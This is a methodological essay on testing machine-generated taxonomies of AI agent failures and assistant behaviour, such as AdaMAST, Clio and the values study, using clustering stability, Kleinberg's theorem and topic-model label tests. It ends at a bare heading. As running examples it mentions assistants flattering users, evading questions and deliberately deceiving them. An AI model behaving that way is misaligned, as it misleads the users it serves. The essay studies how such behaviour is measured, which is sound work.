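AdaMAST, which writes a failure taxonomy for each new agent system, is a good case for these tests because its designers tried several of them. It sorts failures into codes that are system-level (about the software around the agents), specific to an agent's role, or specific to the subject matter. According to *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, no person writes any of the codes, and traces (records of agent runs) support them all.

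Many of the codes nevertheless begin as predictions. After a general look at the domain, the annotator proposes likely system-level and subject-matter failures, then checks individual traces for evidence and keeps only the candidates it can support. It cannot propose role-specific codes this way, because it must first identify the roles from the traces.

This is a sensible way to search, but it makes confirmation easy. An agent run can be hundreds of steps long, and a model looking for "ignored an instruction" or "stopped too early" will often find a passage that fits. The number of rejected candidates would show how strict the evidence requirement is, but the paper doesn't report it. It does report that 203 runs of the generator produced 5,379 raw codes and ended with 4,498, a reduction of 16.4%, though much of that reduction came from removing duplicates and repairing the structure. The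 system already writes down its candidates before looking for evidence, so publishing that list alongside the final taxonomy would provide something close to a no-data baseline.

Four annotator models then apply the draft taxonomy to five new traces. They look for errors independently, agree on which ones to count, assign codes and discuss their disagreements. As they work, they build a shared set of decision rules. If their average Cohen's kappa for broad failure areas is at least 0.75 and the codes cover enough of the errors, the system accepts the taxonomy. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again with five more traces, for up to five rounds.

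The system revises the taxonomy to reach a kappa of 0.75, a score that would be decent evidence of reliability only if it were measured after the taxonomy was finished. If annotators keep confusing "gave up early" with "ran out of budget", merging the two codes can bring the taxonomy closer to the target even though the failures have different causes. Five traces are also so few that a taxonomy can pass by luck. One with a 20% chance of passing each round would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. According to the paper, the procedure shows that the codes can be applied consistently but "does not certify that its codes are correct." A fair estimate of reliability would need new traces and annotators who hadn't taken part in the revisions.

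### AdaMAST and the human experts

To check correctness, AdaMAST used TRAIL, a set of 117 agent traces in which four software engineers had marked the errors using 20 hand-made categories. AdaMAST generated a new taxonomy of 29 codes without using the engineers' labels. A panel of four models then coded the traces, once with the hand-made categories and once with the generated codes. Both sets of results were compared with the engineers' labels at the level of three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors.

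The scores below are Cohen's kappa for agreement with the engineers. The columns show how many of the four models had to report a category before it counted.

| Codes | Panel | One model | Two models | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | Mixed | 0.516 | Not reported | Not reported |
| AdaMAST | Mixed | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| AdaMAST | Four copies of GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.563 |
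| AdaMAST | Mixed, quoting evidence and discussing | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The main result, in the first column, is that the generated codes matched the engineers better than the engineers' own categories did, by 0.682 to 0.516, with the same panel and prompts. This is impressive because the model hadn't seen the labels. But the comparison used the loosest rule, and we don't have scores for the engineers' categories under the stricter rules, so we don't know whether the advantage would hold under those rules.

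In the first column, replacing the mixed panel with four copies of GPT-5.4 lowered the score from 0.682 to 0.625. The team takes this as a sign that the match with the engineers comes from the codes and not from habits shared within one model family. But the single-model panel did better under the stricter rules. When three models had to agree, it scored 0.563 and the mixed panel scored 0.307, with 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. A likely reason is that four different models seldom all report the same error, so a strict rule discards many correct reports, while four copies of one model mostly agree and lose few. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to combine votes than about model-family bias. The mixed panel also included GPT-5.4-mini, the model AdaMAST uses to generate taxonomies, so it was not fully independent of the taxonomy's source.

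Each generated code also had to be matched to one of the engineers' categories, which the appendix says was done in a "judge step". The paper generally uses "judge" for a language model that gives a verdict, and it describes no human check of the matches. The judge found a clean counterpart for 28 of the 29 codes, but some of the matches are generous. For example, it placed both "Tracker incorrect tag configuration" and "Spatial or ordering frame misinterpretation" under "Incorrect Problem Identification". It matched 22 of the codes to five of the engineers' categories. If the judge was too lenient, the generated codes would look closer to human judgment than they are. The engineers could redo the matching without knowing the panel's results, which would take perhaps an hour.

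The panel's kappa with the engineers was only about 0.34 for the 20 specific categories, much lower than for the three areas. According to the paper, the generated codes were never meant to reproduce the 20 categories exactly, and people find such fine distinctions hard too. Both points are fair, but they mean that the evidence supports the broad areas and not the individual codes, which are what the system produces.

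The models agreed far more with one another than with the engineers:

| Comparison, specific categories | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Each model with the engineers | 0.30–0.33 |
| Each pair of models | 0.59–0.79 |

The models had discussed their answers, which explains some of the gap. Still, a researcher without the engineers' labels would have seen kappas of up to 0.79 between models from different developers and concluded that the coding was good. The 0.79 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the two OpenAI models reached only 0.71, so choosing annotators from different developers doesn't guarantee independent opinions.

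### AdaMAST in six domains

AdaMAST also generated taxonomies for six kinds of work, including competitive programming, graduate mathematics and a simulated marketplace. The paper compares them using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes two lists share by the number of distinct codes across both. The average was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 codes would score if they shared five (5/35). Reducing each taxonomy to a fixed set of broad failure families, such as looping or breaking the required format, raised the average to 0.50.

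The low figure shows that the annotator isn't repeating one checklist across domains, but the differences may not have come from the traces. The annotator has information identifying the domain when it proposes candidates. Without seeing any traces, a model could predict that programming agents choose the wrong algorithm and that negotiating agents waste their leverage, and AdaMAST's lists include codes for both.

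The system-level codes are somewhat suspect because they also start as expectations and depend less on the subject. The taxonomies for the marketplace and for a set of science questions had the same six system-level codes. Agents in both settings may fail in the same six ways, or the annotator may have proposed the same six candidates and found something to support each. A no-data baseline for each domain would help distinguish these explanations. If the lists written without traces already overlap by only 0.14 across domains, and each resembles the finished taxonomy for its own domain, then most of the variation came from what the annotator already knew about the six kinds of work.

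## Choosing and testing the number of categories and levels

When Huang and colleagues fixed their tree of Claude's values at five top-level groups and four levels, they also set a target size for every level in between:

size of a level / size of the level below = (top / base)^(1 / (levels − 1))

The base is the 3,307 value labels, which count as the first level. The first row below shows the study's own settings, and the others show how different choices would have changed the tree:

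| Top-level groups | Levels | Target sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3,307 → 380 → 44 → 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 3,307 → 478 → 69 → 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 3,307 → 129 → 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,307 → 652 → 129 → 25 → 5 |

The conversations affect these targets only through the number of labels. Asking for ten top-level groups instead of five also adds about 100 categories near the bottom of the tree.

The two middle levels of the published tree, with 266 and 26 groups, are well below their targets. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the procedure suggests some likely causes. The annotator model merges near-duplicates from different neighborhoods, and a list of short value labels probably has many. A proposed category would presumably also disappear if no lower cluster fit it. When Huang and colleagues used the same procedure on descriptions of users' tasks, they got levels of 6,745, 458 and 30, with the middle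 level close to the roughly 450 that the rule implies. Perhaps task descriptions are more specific than value labels and produce fewer duplicates.

### How splitting a category changes a ranking

Suppose a study finds 300 cases of evasion and 200 of flattery, and reports that evasion is the assistant's most common fault. If the researchers split evasion into refusing to answer (160) and deflecting the question (140), flattery becomes the most common. If they also split flattery into praise for the user (110) and praise for the user's work (90), refusing to answer becomes the most common. The counts are correct in every version, but the ranking depends on how finely the researchers divide each category.

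*Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) notes that k-means heavily penalizes large distances within a cluster. K-means is therefore more likely to split a behavior that takes many forms than one that always sounds much the same. An assistant can evade a question in dozens of ways, while flattery tends to rely on a few adjectives, so evasion could be split and fall in the ranking just because it is more varied.

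The rankings in the values study are sensitive to such choices. Practical values lead with 31.4% of value expressions, but if they were split into two equal groups of 15.7%, epistemic values (22.2%) would rank first. Epistemic values are only slightly ahead of social values (21.4%), and the two would trade places if values worth just over 0.4% of the total moved from the epistemic group to the social one. "Deference to expertise", for example, could reasonably go in either group.

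Merging labels can have the same effect. Among the values that users expressed, "efficiency" ranked second, in 2.6% of conversations, and "clarity" third, in 2.2%. "Clear communication" is listed separately, at 1.4%. If it is merged with "clarity", their combined share is between 2.2% and 3.6%, depending on how many conversations had both labels, and may well exceed that of "efficiency".

Coarse categories can also hide differences between models. If one assistant refuses 160 times and deflects 140 times, and another refuses 60 times and deflects 240 times, both have 300 cases in a single "evasion" category. A user who wants a straight answer would have different experiences with them.

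### Why no algorithm can settle the number

Kleinberg (2002) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* that no method that groups items by the distances between them can meet three simple conditions at once.

- **Scale invariance:** Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups. It shouldn't matter whether we measure in inches or centimeters.
- **Richness:** Every possible way of grouping the items is the result for some set of distances.
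- **Consistency:** If items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

The conflict arises when groups are nested. For example, transcripts might form two distant groups, evasion and flattery, each containing two tight subgroups. By richness, some set of distances must give the two-group answer, and another set must give the four-group answer. We can pull the items in each of the first set's two groups together and push the groups apart until they match the nested arrangement, and by consistency the answer is still two groups. We can also tighten the second set's four groups and push them apart until they form a larger copy of the same arrangement, and by consistency the answer is still four. But under scale invariance, enlarging the arrangement can't change the answer, so the method would have to return both two groups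 and four groups for the same data.

Researchers can cluster data only by giving up one of the conditions. If they fix the number of groups at five, they give up richness, because no data could produce six. If they instead merge everything closer than a fixed distance, they give up scale invariance. The theorem doesn't cover a language model that reads the codes and groups them directly, because it doesn't rely on distances alone. But a model also has to return either two groups or four, and the prompt and the model's tendencies will influence which it returns.

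Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what clustering is for. Social classes, for example, can depend on who owns the means of production, as Marx thought, or on occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact. Researchers' choice of what to measure largely determines which classes they can find. Hennig lists 13 properties that people may want in clusters, including small differences within each cluster, wide gaps between clusters, stability and a low number of clusters. Some of these conflict. Stability is often easier to achieve with a few broad clusters, but a safety team that wants to learn about a whole cluster by reading one transcript needs narrow ones.

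Hennig also points out that a real category need not form a cluster. Men and women may give much the same answers to an attitude survey, so clustering the answers wouldn't separate them. Likewise, an assistant that makes an honest mistake and one that deliberately deceives the user may write identical replies, and no algorithm could recover this important distinction from the text of those replies.

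Hennig argues that some numbers of categories are better than others, because the world limits which classifications work and some distinctions seem unavoidable on close inspection. He asks researchers to say what they want from their clusters and why, so that others can judge whether the method suits that purpose. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) adds that computing a clustering always constructs a classification, even when the user hopes to find one that already exists. To claim that divisions in behavior are real, researchers therefore need knowledge of the subject and, in most cases, tests on the data.

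### Resampling and prediction strength

A basic test is whether the categories stay much the same when the data change slightly. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure. Researchers draw many random subsamples of the transcripts, cluster each into k groups, and compare each pair of groupings on the transcripts they share, for instance with the adjusted Rand index. They average the results and repeat the process for other values of k. Subsamples that are too small may lose the structure in the data, while groupings of subsamples that include nearly the whole dataset will agree simply because they share most of their transcripts.

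For example, if the data form four tight clusters at the corners of a square, only k = 4 gives the same grouping in every subsample. With k = 2, the algorithm may pair the clusters side by side in one subsample and top to bottom in the next. With k = 5, it has to split one cluster, and which one it splits will vary.

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, developed a stricter version that treats clustering as a prediction problem. It works like this:

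1. Split the transcripts at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Cluster each half separately into k groups.
3. Assign each test transcript to the nearest center from the training half.
4. For each cluster in the test half, take every pair of transcripts and calculate the share of pairs that the training centers also put together.
5. Record the score of the worst cluster.
6. Repeat with new random splits and average the results. This average is the prediction strength for k.
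7. Try other values of k and keep the largest one with a prediction strength of at least 0.8 or 0.9.

Suppose the test half has 12 transcripts in three clusters of four. Each cluster contains six pairs.

| Test cluster | How the training centers divide it | Pairs still together | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four together | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Three and one | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Two and two | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

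The score for this split is 0.33, although the average of the three clusters is 0.61. Tibshirani and Walther use the worst cluster because an average over many clusters can hide a bad one. If the data have ten real groups and the researchers ask for 11 clusters, nine groups may come out intact every time. The average agreement would then be about 0.9, and the extra cluster would go unnoticed.

They tried the method on gene activity in tumors from 85 breast cancer patients, in which an earlier study had found at least four interesting classes. They cut a hierarchical tree into one, two, three and four groups and got prediction strengths of 1.00, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34. The score for a single group is always 1 because it contains everything, and the other scores were too low for any of the divisions to count as reliable. They warned that the tree might form quite different groups in each half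 of the data. When they used k-means for the prediction step instead, the main division still scored only 0.59, although one of the four classes was well separated, especially from the class labeled "Normal". Having only about 42 patients in each half probably lowered the scores too.

Researchers can also calculate the score for each transcript as the share of the other transcripts in its cluster that stay grouped with it. Transcripts with low scores lie near a boundary. If a third of the "flattery" cluster scores below 0.6, the reported frequency of flattery depends heavily on where the boundary happened to fall.

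In a system like Clio, a language model draws the boundaries above the bottom level, so there are no centers to use in step 3. Researchers could instead have the model build categories from each half, then assign the test transcripts to the training half's categories and do the rest of the calculation as before. The threshold of 0.8 to 0.9 needs some caution because Tibshirani and Walther arrived at it in experiments with well-separated clusters, and conversations seldom separate so neatly.

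### Stable groups in a continuum

K-means can pass both tests on data that contain no groups. Suppose an assistant's replies are spread evenly from blunt to gushing. With k = 2, k-means minimizes the squared distances by cutting the range at its midpoint. Across samples of 10,000 transcripts, the cut will usually move by less than 1% of the range, so two runs will agree on more than 99% of the transcripts. The prediction strength will also be close to 1. Researchers might then report two stable styles, "blunt" and "gushing", though most replies are somewhere in between.

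This happens because the data have a single best cut, so any large sample will put the cut near the same place. Von Luxburg reviews a proof that if an idealized k-means always finds the best solution, and there is only one, the clusters become perfectly stable as the sample grows, even if k is wrong. Instability appears when several solutions are equally good. If replies varied as evenly and as widely in length as in tone, the data would fill a square. A cut by tone and a cut by length would be equally good, and runs would alternate between them. If the square were stretched slightly in one direction, the clusters would become stable again with enough transcripts. Stability can therefore reflect the symmetry of the data rather than the presence of clusters, as *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) also notes.

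The proof is less of a problem in practice because ordinary k-means starts from random centers and doesn't always find the best solution. If k is larger than the number of well-separated clusters, different starting points lead it to split different clusters, so the results vary. Von Luxburg also concludes that high instability usually means a boundary runs through a crowded region. She thinks stable boundaries tend to run through sparse regions, although there are counterexamples.

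Therefore, although instability is a clear warning, a stable taxonomy may still have no gaps between its categories. This matters for Clio, which uses large samples of data that Tamkin and colleagues describe as a continuum. Stable clusters are least surprising under these conditions.

### Comparison with structureless data

To interpret a stability score, researchers need to know what score data without clusters would produce. Von Luxburg shows that instability tends to rise with k even when points are spread evenly over a square, so choosing the most stable k without a correction can favor small values of k. In a common correction, researchers create reference data by shuffling the first number in every embedding among the transcripts, then the second, and so on. They run the same clustering on the shuffled data and divide the real data's instability by the shuffled data's instability.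 A ratio well below 1 suggests that the real data have more structure. Von Luxburg reports that in her experience this correction often makes no difference, though she hadn't studied it thoroughly.

Scrambling can also mislead, because it destroys correlations as well as clusters. Suppose longer replies are also warmer, so the transcripts lie along a diagonal line with no gaps. Shuffling length and warmth separately turns the line into a filled square. With k = 2, k-means is stable on the line and unstable on the square, so the comparison appears to show two clusters when the only difference is that length and warmth are correlated in the real data. Embeddings have many such correlations. A fairer reference would be a single cloud of random points with the same spread and correlations as the real data. Here that cloud would also be long and thin, and k-means would divide it about as reliably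 as it divides the real transcripts.

### Reporting several sizes and checking parents

Even with these tests, there may be no single right number of categories, so it helps to report results for several. A team that prefers 20 categories could also run the analysis with 10 and 40, choosing these numbers before seeing any results. "Evasion is more common than flattery" is a strong finding if it holds for all three numbers. If it holds only with 10 categories, the team can still report 300 cases of evasion, but should add that 160 were refusals and 140 were deflections. Coders tend to agree less on finer categories, so the finest level isn't necessarily the best one to report.

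Levels need a separate test because each category in the tree has only one parent. In the values study, the annotator model identified "personal autonomy", "team autonomy" in work settings, "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education. Huang and colleagues see this as a strength of the hierarchy because it preserves differences between contexts that a single label would erase. That is a reasonable defense, but no top-level category groups these values together, so the top level doesn't show how often Claude supports autonomy.

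Researchers can find doubtful placements by repeating the step that assigns children to parents, with the parents in a different random order each time. If "deference to expertise" goes to epistemic values in 11 of 20 runs and to social values in the other 9, its placement in the published tree is close to a coin toss. By adding up all such children, researchers can report a range for each parent instead of a single percentage. If the ranges for epistemic and social values overlap, they shouldn't report the order of the two as a finding.

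A category could also have several parents. The percentages would no longer add up to 100, but readers could see the full extent of each parent category.

### Clustering codes or having a model group them

Some researchers don't choose k themselves. They have a language model group the codes directly, or they use an algorithm that determines the number of clusters. Parfenova, Graus and Pfeffer (*From Quotes to Concepts*, 2026) tested both approaches on Dutch parliamentary debates. Language models first gave each statement a code of a few words. The researchers then grouped the codes for 5,000 statements and compared the category names with the 42 subtopics that people had assigned to the debates.

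In the table, HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups items in dense regions and leaves out items outside them. The researcher sets the minimum cluster size. The HDBSCAN rows also use different embedding models. Name similarity is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two labels share in the same order.

| Method | Statements grouped | Categories | Name similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN, clusters of at least 50 | 96% | 3 | 0.111 |
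| HDBSCAN, clusters of at least 20 | 52% | 49 | 0.038 |
| HDBSCAN, clusters of at least 10 | 60% | 80 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 67 | 0.248 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 33% | 83 | 0.057 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 33 | 0.001 |

The researchers did not preset the number of categories (k), and the same statements produced anywhere from 3 to 83. With HDBSCAN, the minimum cluster size strongly affected the number. The language models worked through batches of 200 to 500 items, and the researchers merged categories from different batches if their names were similar enough or their members overlapped by at least 20%. Changing those thresholds would change the number of categories, so studies that use such a method should report and vary them just as they would k.

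Parfenova and colleagues conclude that clustering covers more of the material, while direct grouping gives names closer to the human ones. The coverage claim is well supported for HDBSCAN, but the naming claim depends mostly on DeepSeek. The other two models scored below the best clustering run on name similarity. On another measure, which uses embeddings to compare the labels' meanings, DeepSeek's lead was small, at 0.328 to 0.300. All three models beat clustering on that measure when the researchers used the 16 broader policy areas instead of the subtopics.

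DeepSeek's score also probably covers only the statements it grouped, which were a fifth of the total. If the rest had counted as zero, its average could not have exceeded 0.203. The model may have grouped only the easiest statements, so its category names might score worse if it had to place every statement. Selective coverage also affects frequencies, because a category with 10% of the grouped statements would account for only 2% of the debates.

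Automatic quality scores wouldn't have settled the choice either. The researchers clustered a larger set of 20,000 statements in several ways and scored each result by how compact and well separated its clusters were. The top-scoring result had 18 clusters but left out 95.6% of the statements. Other high-scoring results had between 4 and 302 clusters.

Parfenova and colleagues suggest using clustering to cover the whole collection and a language model to name the categories within it, but they haven't tested this combination. Wan and colleagues found that clusters in TnT-LLM's competitors follow subject matter more easily than intent, and the combination would keep this weakness in studies of behavior. The Dutch labels also describe subjects rather than behaviors, and people assigned them to whole debates, so even a procedural remark in a healthcare debate is labeled healthcare. The comparison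 is therefore weak evidence about which method would better separate evasion from flattery.

### Structured and flat lists

Researchers can also test whether they need levels at all by comparing a taxonomy with a flat list of codes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* did this with AdaMAST, whose full taxonomy has system-level, role-specific and subject-specific branches. Over three runs with different random seeds, the full taxonomy scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the flat list on TheoremQA, which tests the use of mathematical and scientific theorems, and 1.7 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Neither difference was statistically conclusive. The paper therefore calls the three branches a practical scaffold and doesn't claim that they are the best way to divide failures.

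A related experiment on TheoremQA shows how noisy such comparisons are. An agent system received feedback on its failures in one of three forms. Its average accuracy was 56.7% with structured codes, 61.1% with a prose summary of the same diagnosis, and 56.7% with raw excerpts from its runs. Individual runs with raw excerpts ranged from 50.0% to 66.7%. Every individual score is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a test of 30 questions. If the comparison of structured and flat lists used the same test, the 3.3-point advantage in that comparison amounts to one extra correct answer per run.

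Both experiments measure whether a taxonomy helps an agent improve, so even a clear advantage for the structured version wouldn't have shown that failures really divide into three branches. A flat list could be just as useful to an agent but much harder for a person to read. If the branches are meant to help readers, researchers can test whether they do by giving people either the structured list or the flat one and measuring how quickly and accurately they find the right code for a new transcript.

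## Checking that category names fit the transcripts under them

People can assign the right code to a new transcript only if the code's name describes the transcripts already in the category. The tests of stability and granularity don't check this. A pipeline could form the same group of transcripts in every run and give it the same misleading name each time.

Researchers first met this problem with topic models, which social scientists used to sort large collections of text for years before language models could do so. A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. The researcher then names each topic, and might choose "healthcare" for one whose most probable words are "doctor", "medicine", "health" and "patient".

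### Intruding words

Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether the models that predicted best also produced topics that made sense to people. They asked people to find the intruder among six words shown in random order. Five were the most probable words in a topic, and the intruder was improbable in that topic but common in another. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", people can only guess, which suggests the topic has no clear meaning.

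People sometimes picked one of the topic's own words as the intruder. A topic from *New York Times* articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis".

A second task tested whether topics suited the documents assigned to them. People read a document's title and opening sentences, then had to pick out which of four topics the model had not assigned to it. This was easy with the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and hard with the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

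Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen text best, but people did worst at finding intruders in its topics. This may be partly because the model links related topics, so an intruder could come from a topic close to the one being shown. That would make the task harder even if the topics made sense. Still, models that predicted better did not have more interpretable topics, and often had less interpretable ones.

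### Coherence scores

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for an automatic substitute. The usual choice was a coherence score called normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. It measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI = log(P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))) / −log P(both)

Suppose two words each appear in 1% of short passages. If they are unrelated, they appear together in 0.01% of passages, and NPMI is 0. NPMI rises to about 0.74 if they appear together in 0.5% of passages, and to 1 if they always appear together. A topic's score combines the NPMI values for all pairs of its leading words.

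Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers introducing neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had systematically tested this with people. The evidence that NPMI tracks human judgment came from older models. Newer ones often use word representations closely related to the co-occurrence statistics behind NPMI, so they can score well without explaining the documents any better to a reader. In the researchers' own comparison, there were winners by the automatic score but not by people's ratings or intruder tests.

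Their examples suggest that a topic can score higher because it is narrower and full of words that rarely occur apart. One neural topic, "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae", scored 0.456, while an older model's "station, line, bridge, railway, trains" scored 0.274, though both are coherent.

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper conflict on specialist material. The study ran six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and collected nearly 4,000 judgments from ten philosophy students. Top2Vec had the best coherence scores but did worst on the intruder task, with 69% accuracy, while BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and did best, with 90%.

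The study also tested whether people can tell neighboring topics apart, using a new task. Students saw eight words and had to decide whether they came from one topic or two. In half of the cases, the researchers had mixed the top four words from each of two topics chosen because they were easy to confuse. Top2Vec did best on this task, so its topics were distinct from one another even though people found them hard to make sense of individually. Agreement among the students (kappa) was 0.69 for finding intruders but only 0.27 for detecting mixtures, so categories that look clear on their own can be difficult to tell apart.

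Students found an intruder less often when it was closer in meaning to the topic's own words, and some models happened to get easier intruders than others. Correcting for this didn't change the ranking of the models, but researchers comparing categories should check that the test is about equally hard for each one.

### Testing the label itself

A topic's word list can be coherent and still leave its name in doubt. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) gives the example of a topic that might be about "healthcare" or "reproductive rights". If female legislators discuss this topic more than male legislators do, the finding means something different under each name.

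Ying and colleagues reviewed 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals. Nineteen printed word lists, and 11 of those offered no other evidence of what the topics meant. Only five reported a check on the topics' meaning designed for that study. The researchers in these studies had no doubt read many of the documents too, but readers couldn't see or repeat that work. Ying and colleagues therefore designed tasks in which crowdworkers test the researchers' labels as well as the word lists, and tried the tasks on Facebook posts by U.S. senators.

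Because these tasks start from labels that someone has already chosen, they can show that a label fits the transcripts under it, but not whether other people would have come up with the same label.

### ProxAnn, step by step

Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, had readers name the category themselves. Their procedure has three steps:

1. **Name the category.** A reader sees seven documents that the model associates strongly with a topic, along with 15 keywords, and writes a name for what they have in common.
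2. **Rate new documents.** The reader sees seven more documents, one at a time, and rates how well each fits the name, from 1 (it doesn't fit) to 5 (it does). These range from strongly to weakly associated with the topic, and one with almost no association serves as a control.
3. **Rank the documents.** The reader puts the new documents in order of how well they represent the category.

For example, someone who has named a group of bills "healthcare" might give a 5 to a law on responding to the coronavirus and a 3 to one on meat inspection. Researchers can then check whether readers' ratings agree with one another and with the model's estimates.

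They tested eight topics from each of three models on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of bills in the U.S. Congress. At least four crowdworkers judged each topic, though the researchers later removed some poor-quality responses. In a pilot, they also used six clusters built from Wikipedia's own category labels to see how well people could do the task when the categories were good. The table gives agreement between readers as Krippendorff's alpha:

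| Categories | Rating new documents | Ranking them |
|---|---|---|
| Built from Wikipedia's labels | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia, LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia, CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia, BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills, LDA | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills, CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills, BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Readers agreed closely on the clusters built from true labels, so Hoyle and colleagues argue that low agreement elsewhere probably means the topics are bad, not that the task is unclear. This is convincing for Wikipedia but less so for the bills, because the pilot didn't include any legislation and crowdworkers may find it harder to judge. A team studying agent failures would have the same problem if its readers weren't programmers.

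Readers can also interpret the same topic very differently. One topic from the bills had the keywords "act, consumer, credit, employee, card", and the names readers chose for it included "Labor Laws and Protections" and "Individual Protection Laws". A bill to protect credit card customers fits the second name but not the first.

LDA, a method from 2003, matched readers' judgments at least as well as the newer methods did. BERTopic matched them least well, and for several of its topics the readers' ratings were negatively correlated with the model's estimates. Yet BERTopic had the clearest word lists in the philosophy study. The two studies used different texts, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason to test a category's documents as well as its description.

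Hoyle and colleagues also had language models do all three steps in place of a reader. For single documents, they estimated the probability that a model's judgments were at least as close to the other readers' as a randomly chosen person's were. This probability was between 0.56 and 0.71 for GPT-4o mini, depending on the task and dataset. Most of the larger models did about as well, while the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was usually much worse than a person.

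The models were weaker at ranking whole topics from best to worst. Their rankings usually correlated with people's at below 0.5, though one person's ranking matched the others' no better. NPMI barely correlated with the human rankings.

A language model can therefore stand in for one reader, but Hoyle and colleagues point out that disagreement among several readers is one of the best signs of a bad category. Five runs of one model won't reproduce that disagreement. The model checking a machine-generated taxonomy may also share the annotator model's habits and readily accept names it would have chosen itself.

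### Adapting the procedure to transcripts

To check a category such as "flattery", a team could give at least three readers seven of its transcripts, without the machine-generated name, and ask each reader to write a name for the category and a one-sentence rule for what belongs in it. The team should draw the transcripts at random, because the seven best examples would make almost any category look coherent. If the readers write "praises weak work", "is friendly" and "agrees with the user", the category probably mixes several behaviors.

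The readers then judge new transcripts against their own rules, while a second group judges the same transcripts using only the machine's name and definition. If the first group sorts them well and the second does not, the category is sound but needs a better name.

The new transcripts should include near misses, which belong to the most similar neighboring category. In a pipeline that uses k-means, these are transcripts in other clusters that lie closest to the center of this one. Where a model wrote the categories directly, the team can ask which pairs its coders most often confuse. In the following invented example, "flattery" has a neighboring category called "deserved praise", and separate groups of readers test two possible names:

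| Transcripts shown (20 of each) | Accepted as "flattery" | Accepted as "praise" |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the category | 18 | 19 |
| Near misses from "deserved praise" | 3 | 18 |
| Unrelated transcripts | 0 | 0 |

Without the near misses, both names seem to fit very well, "praise" slightly better than "flattery". The near misses show that "praise" fits the neighboring category just as well. If readers had also accepted 15 of the 20 near misses as "flattery", the team would have had to rewrite the definitions or merge the two categories.

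Length is a greater problem for transcripts than for the documents in ProxAnn, which cut each one to 1,000 characters. If an agent ignores an instruction at step 140 of a run, the opening lines won't show it. The team could show readers the relevant passage instead, but if the annotator model selects that passage, readers will see only the evidence for the model's code. Some readers should therefore read whole transcripts, even if the team can then test fewer.

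### The review of Clio's clusters

In Anthropic's review of Clio, one of the larger published checks of this kind, Tamkin and colleagues examined 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters, about 32 per cluster. One hundred of the clusters came from random conversations and 83 from conversations that automated safety tools had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster "did not clearly belong" there. Many of these errors were subtle. For example, a cluster about business case studies included a request to analyze a stock. The reviewers judged 99% of the cluster titles accurate for random conversations and 96% for flagged ones. A further review of 1,094 assignments to higher-level categories found 97% of the category titles accurate.

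This is good evidence that Clio's clusters mostly contain what their titles describe. But an average of three percent could come from about one misplaced conversation in every cluster, or from five or six clusters in which no conversation fits the title. A table of the worst clusters would show which it was.

The review also counted only conversations wrongly placed in a cluster, not those that belonged there but were placed elsewhere. A "flattery" cluster could contain only flattery and still hold just a third of the flattery in the dataset. To find the rest, reviewers would have to search the neighboring clusters, which is another use for near misses.

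A review like this favors vague titles, because a broader title excludes fewer conversations. Reviewers who rejected titles for flagged conversations usually did so because the title described the type of harm too generically. They evidently noticed some vagueness, but the percentage of titles judged accurate doesn't show how specific the accepted ones were. Asking readers to choose between a cluster's title and the titles of neighboring clusters would penalize vague titles.

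The paper's examples of right and wrong assignments are summaries, which suggests that reviewers compared titles with summaries instead of full conversations. If so, errors in the summaries add to the 3%. In a separate check of 200 conversations, 93% of the random ones had accurate summaries. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 90% of ordinary conversations have both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster (0.93 × 0.97). Inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the user's requests in a long conversation and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Harmful categories could therefore include conversations that were mostly about something else. Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on synthetic conversations, partly because checking each step alone can miss errors that are correlated across steps.

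### Approving labels and coding blind

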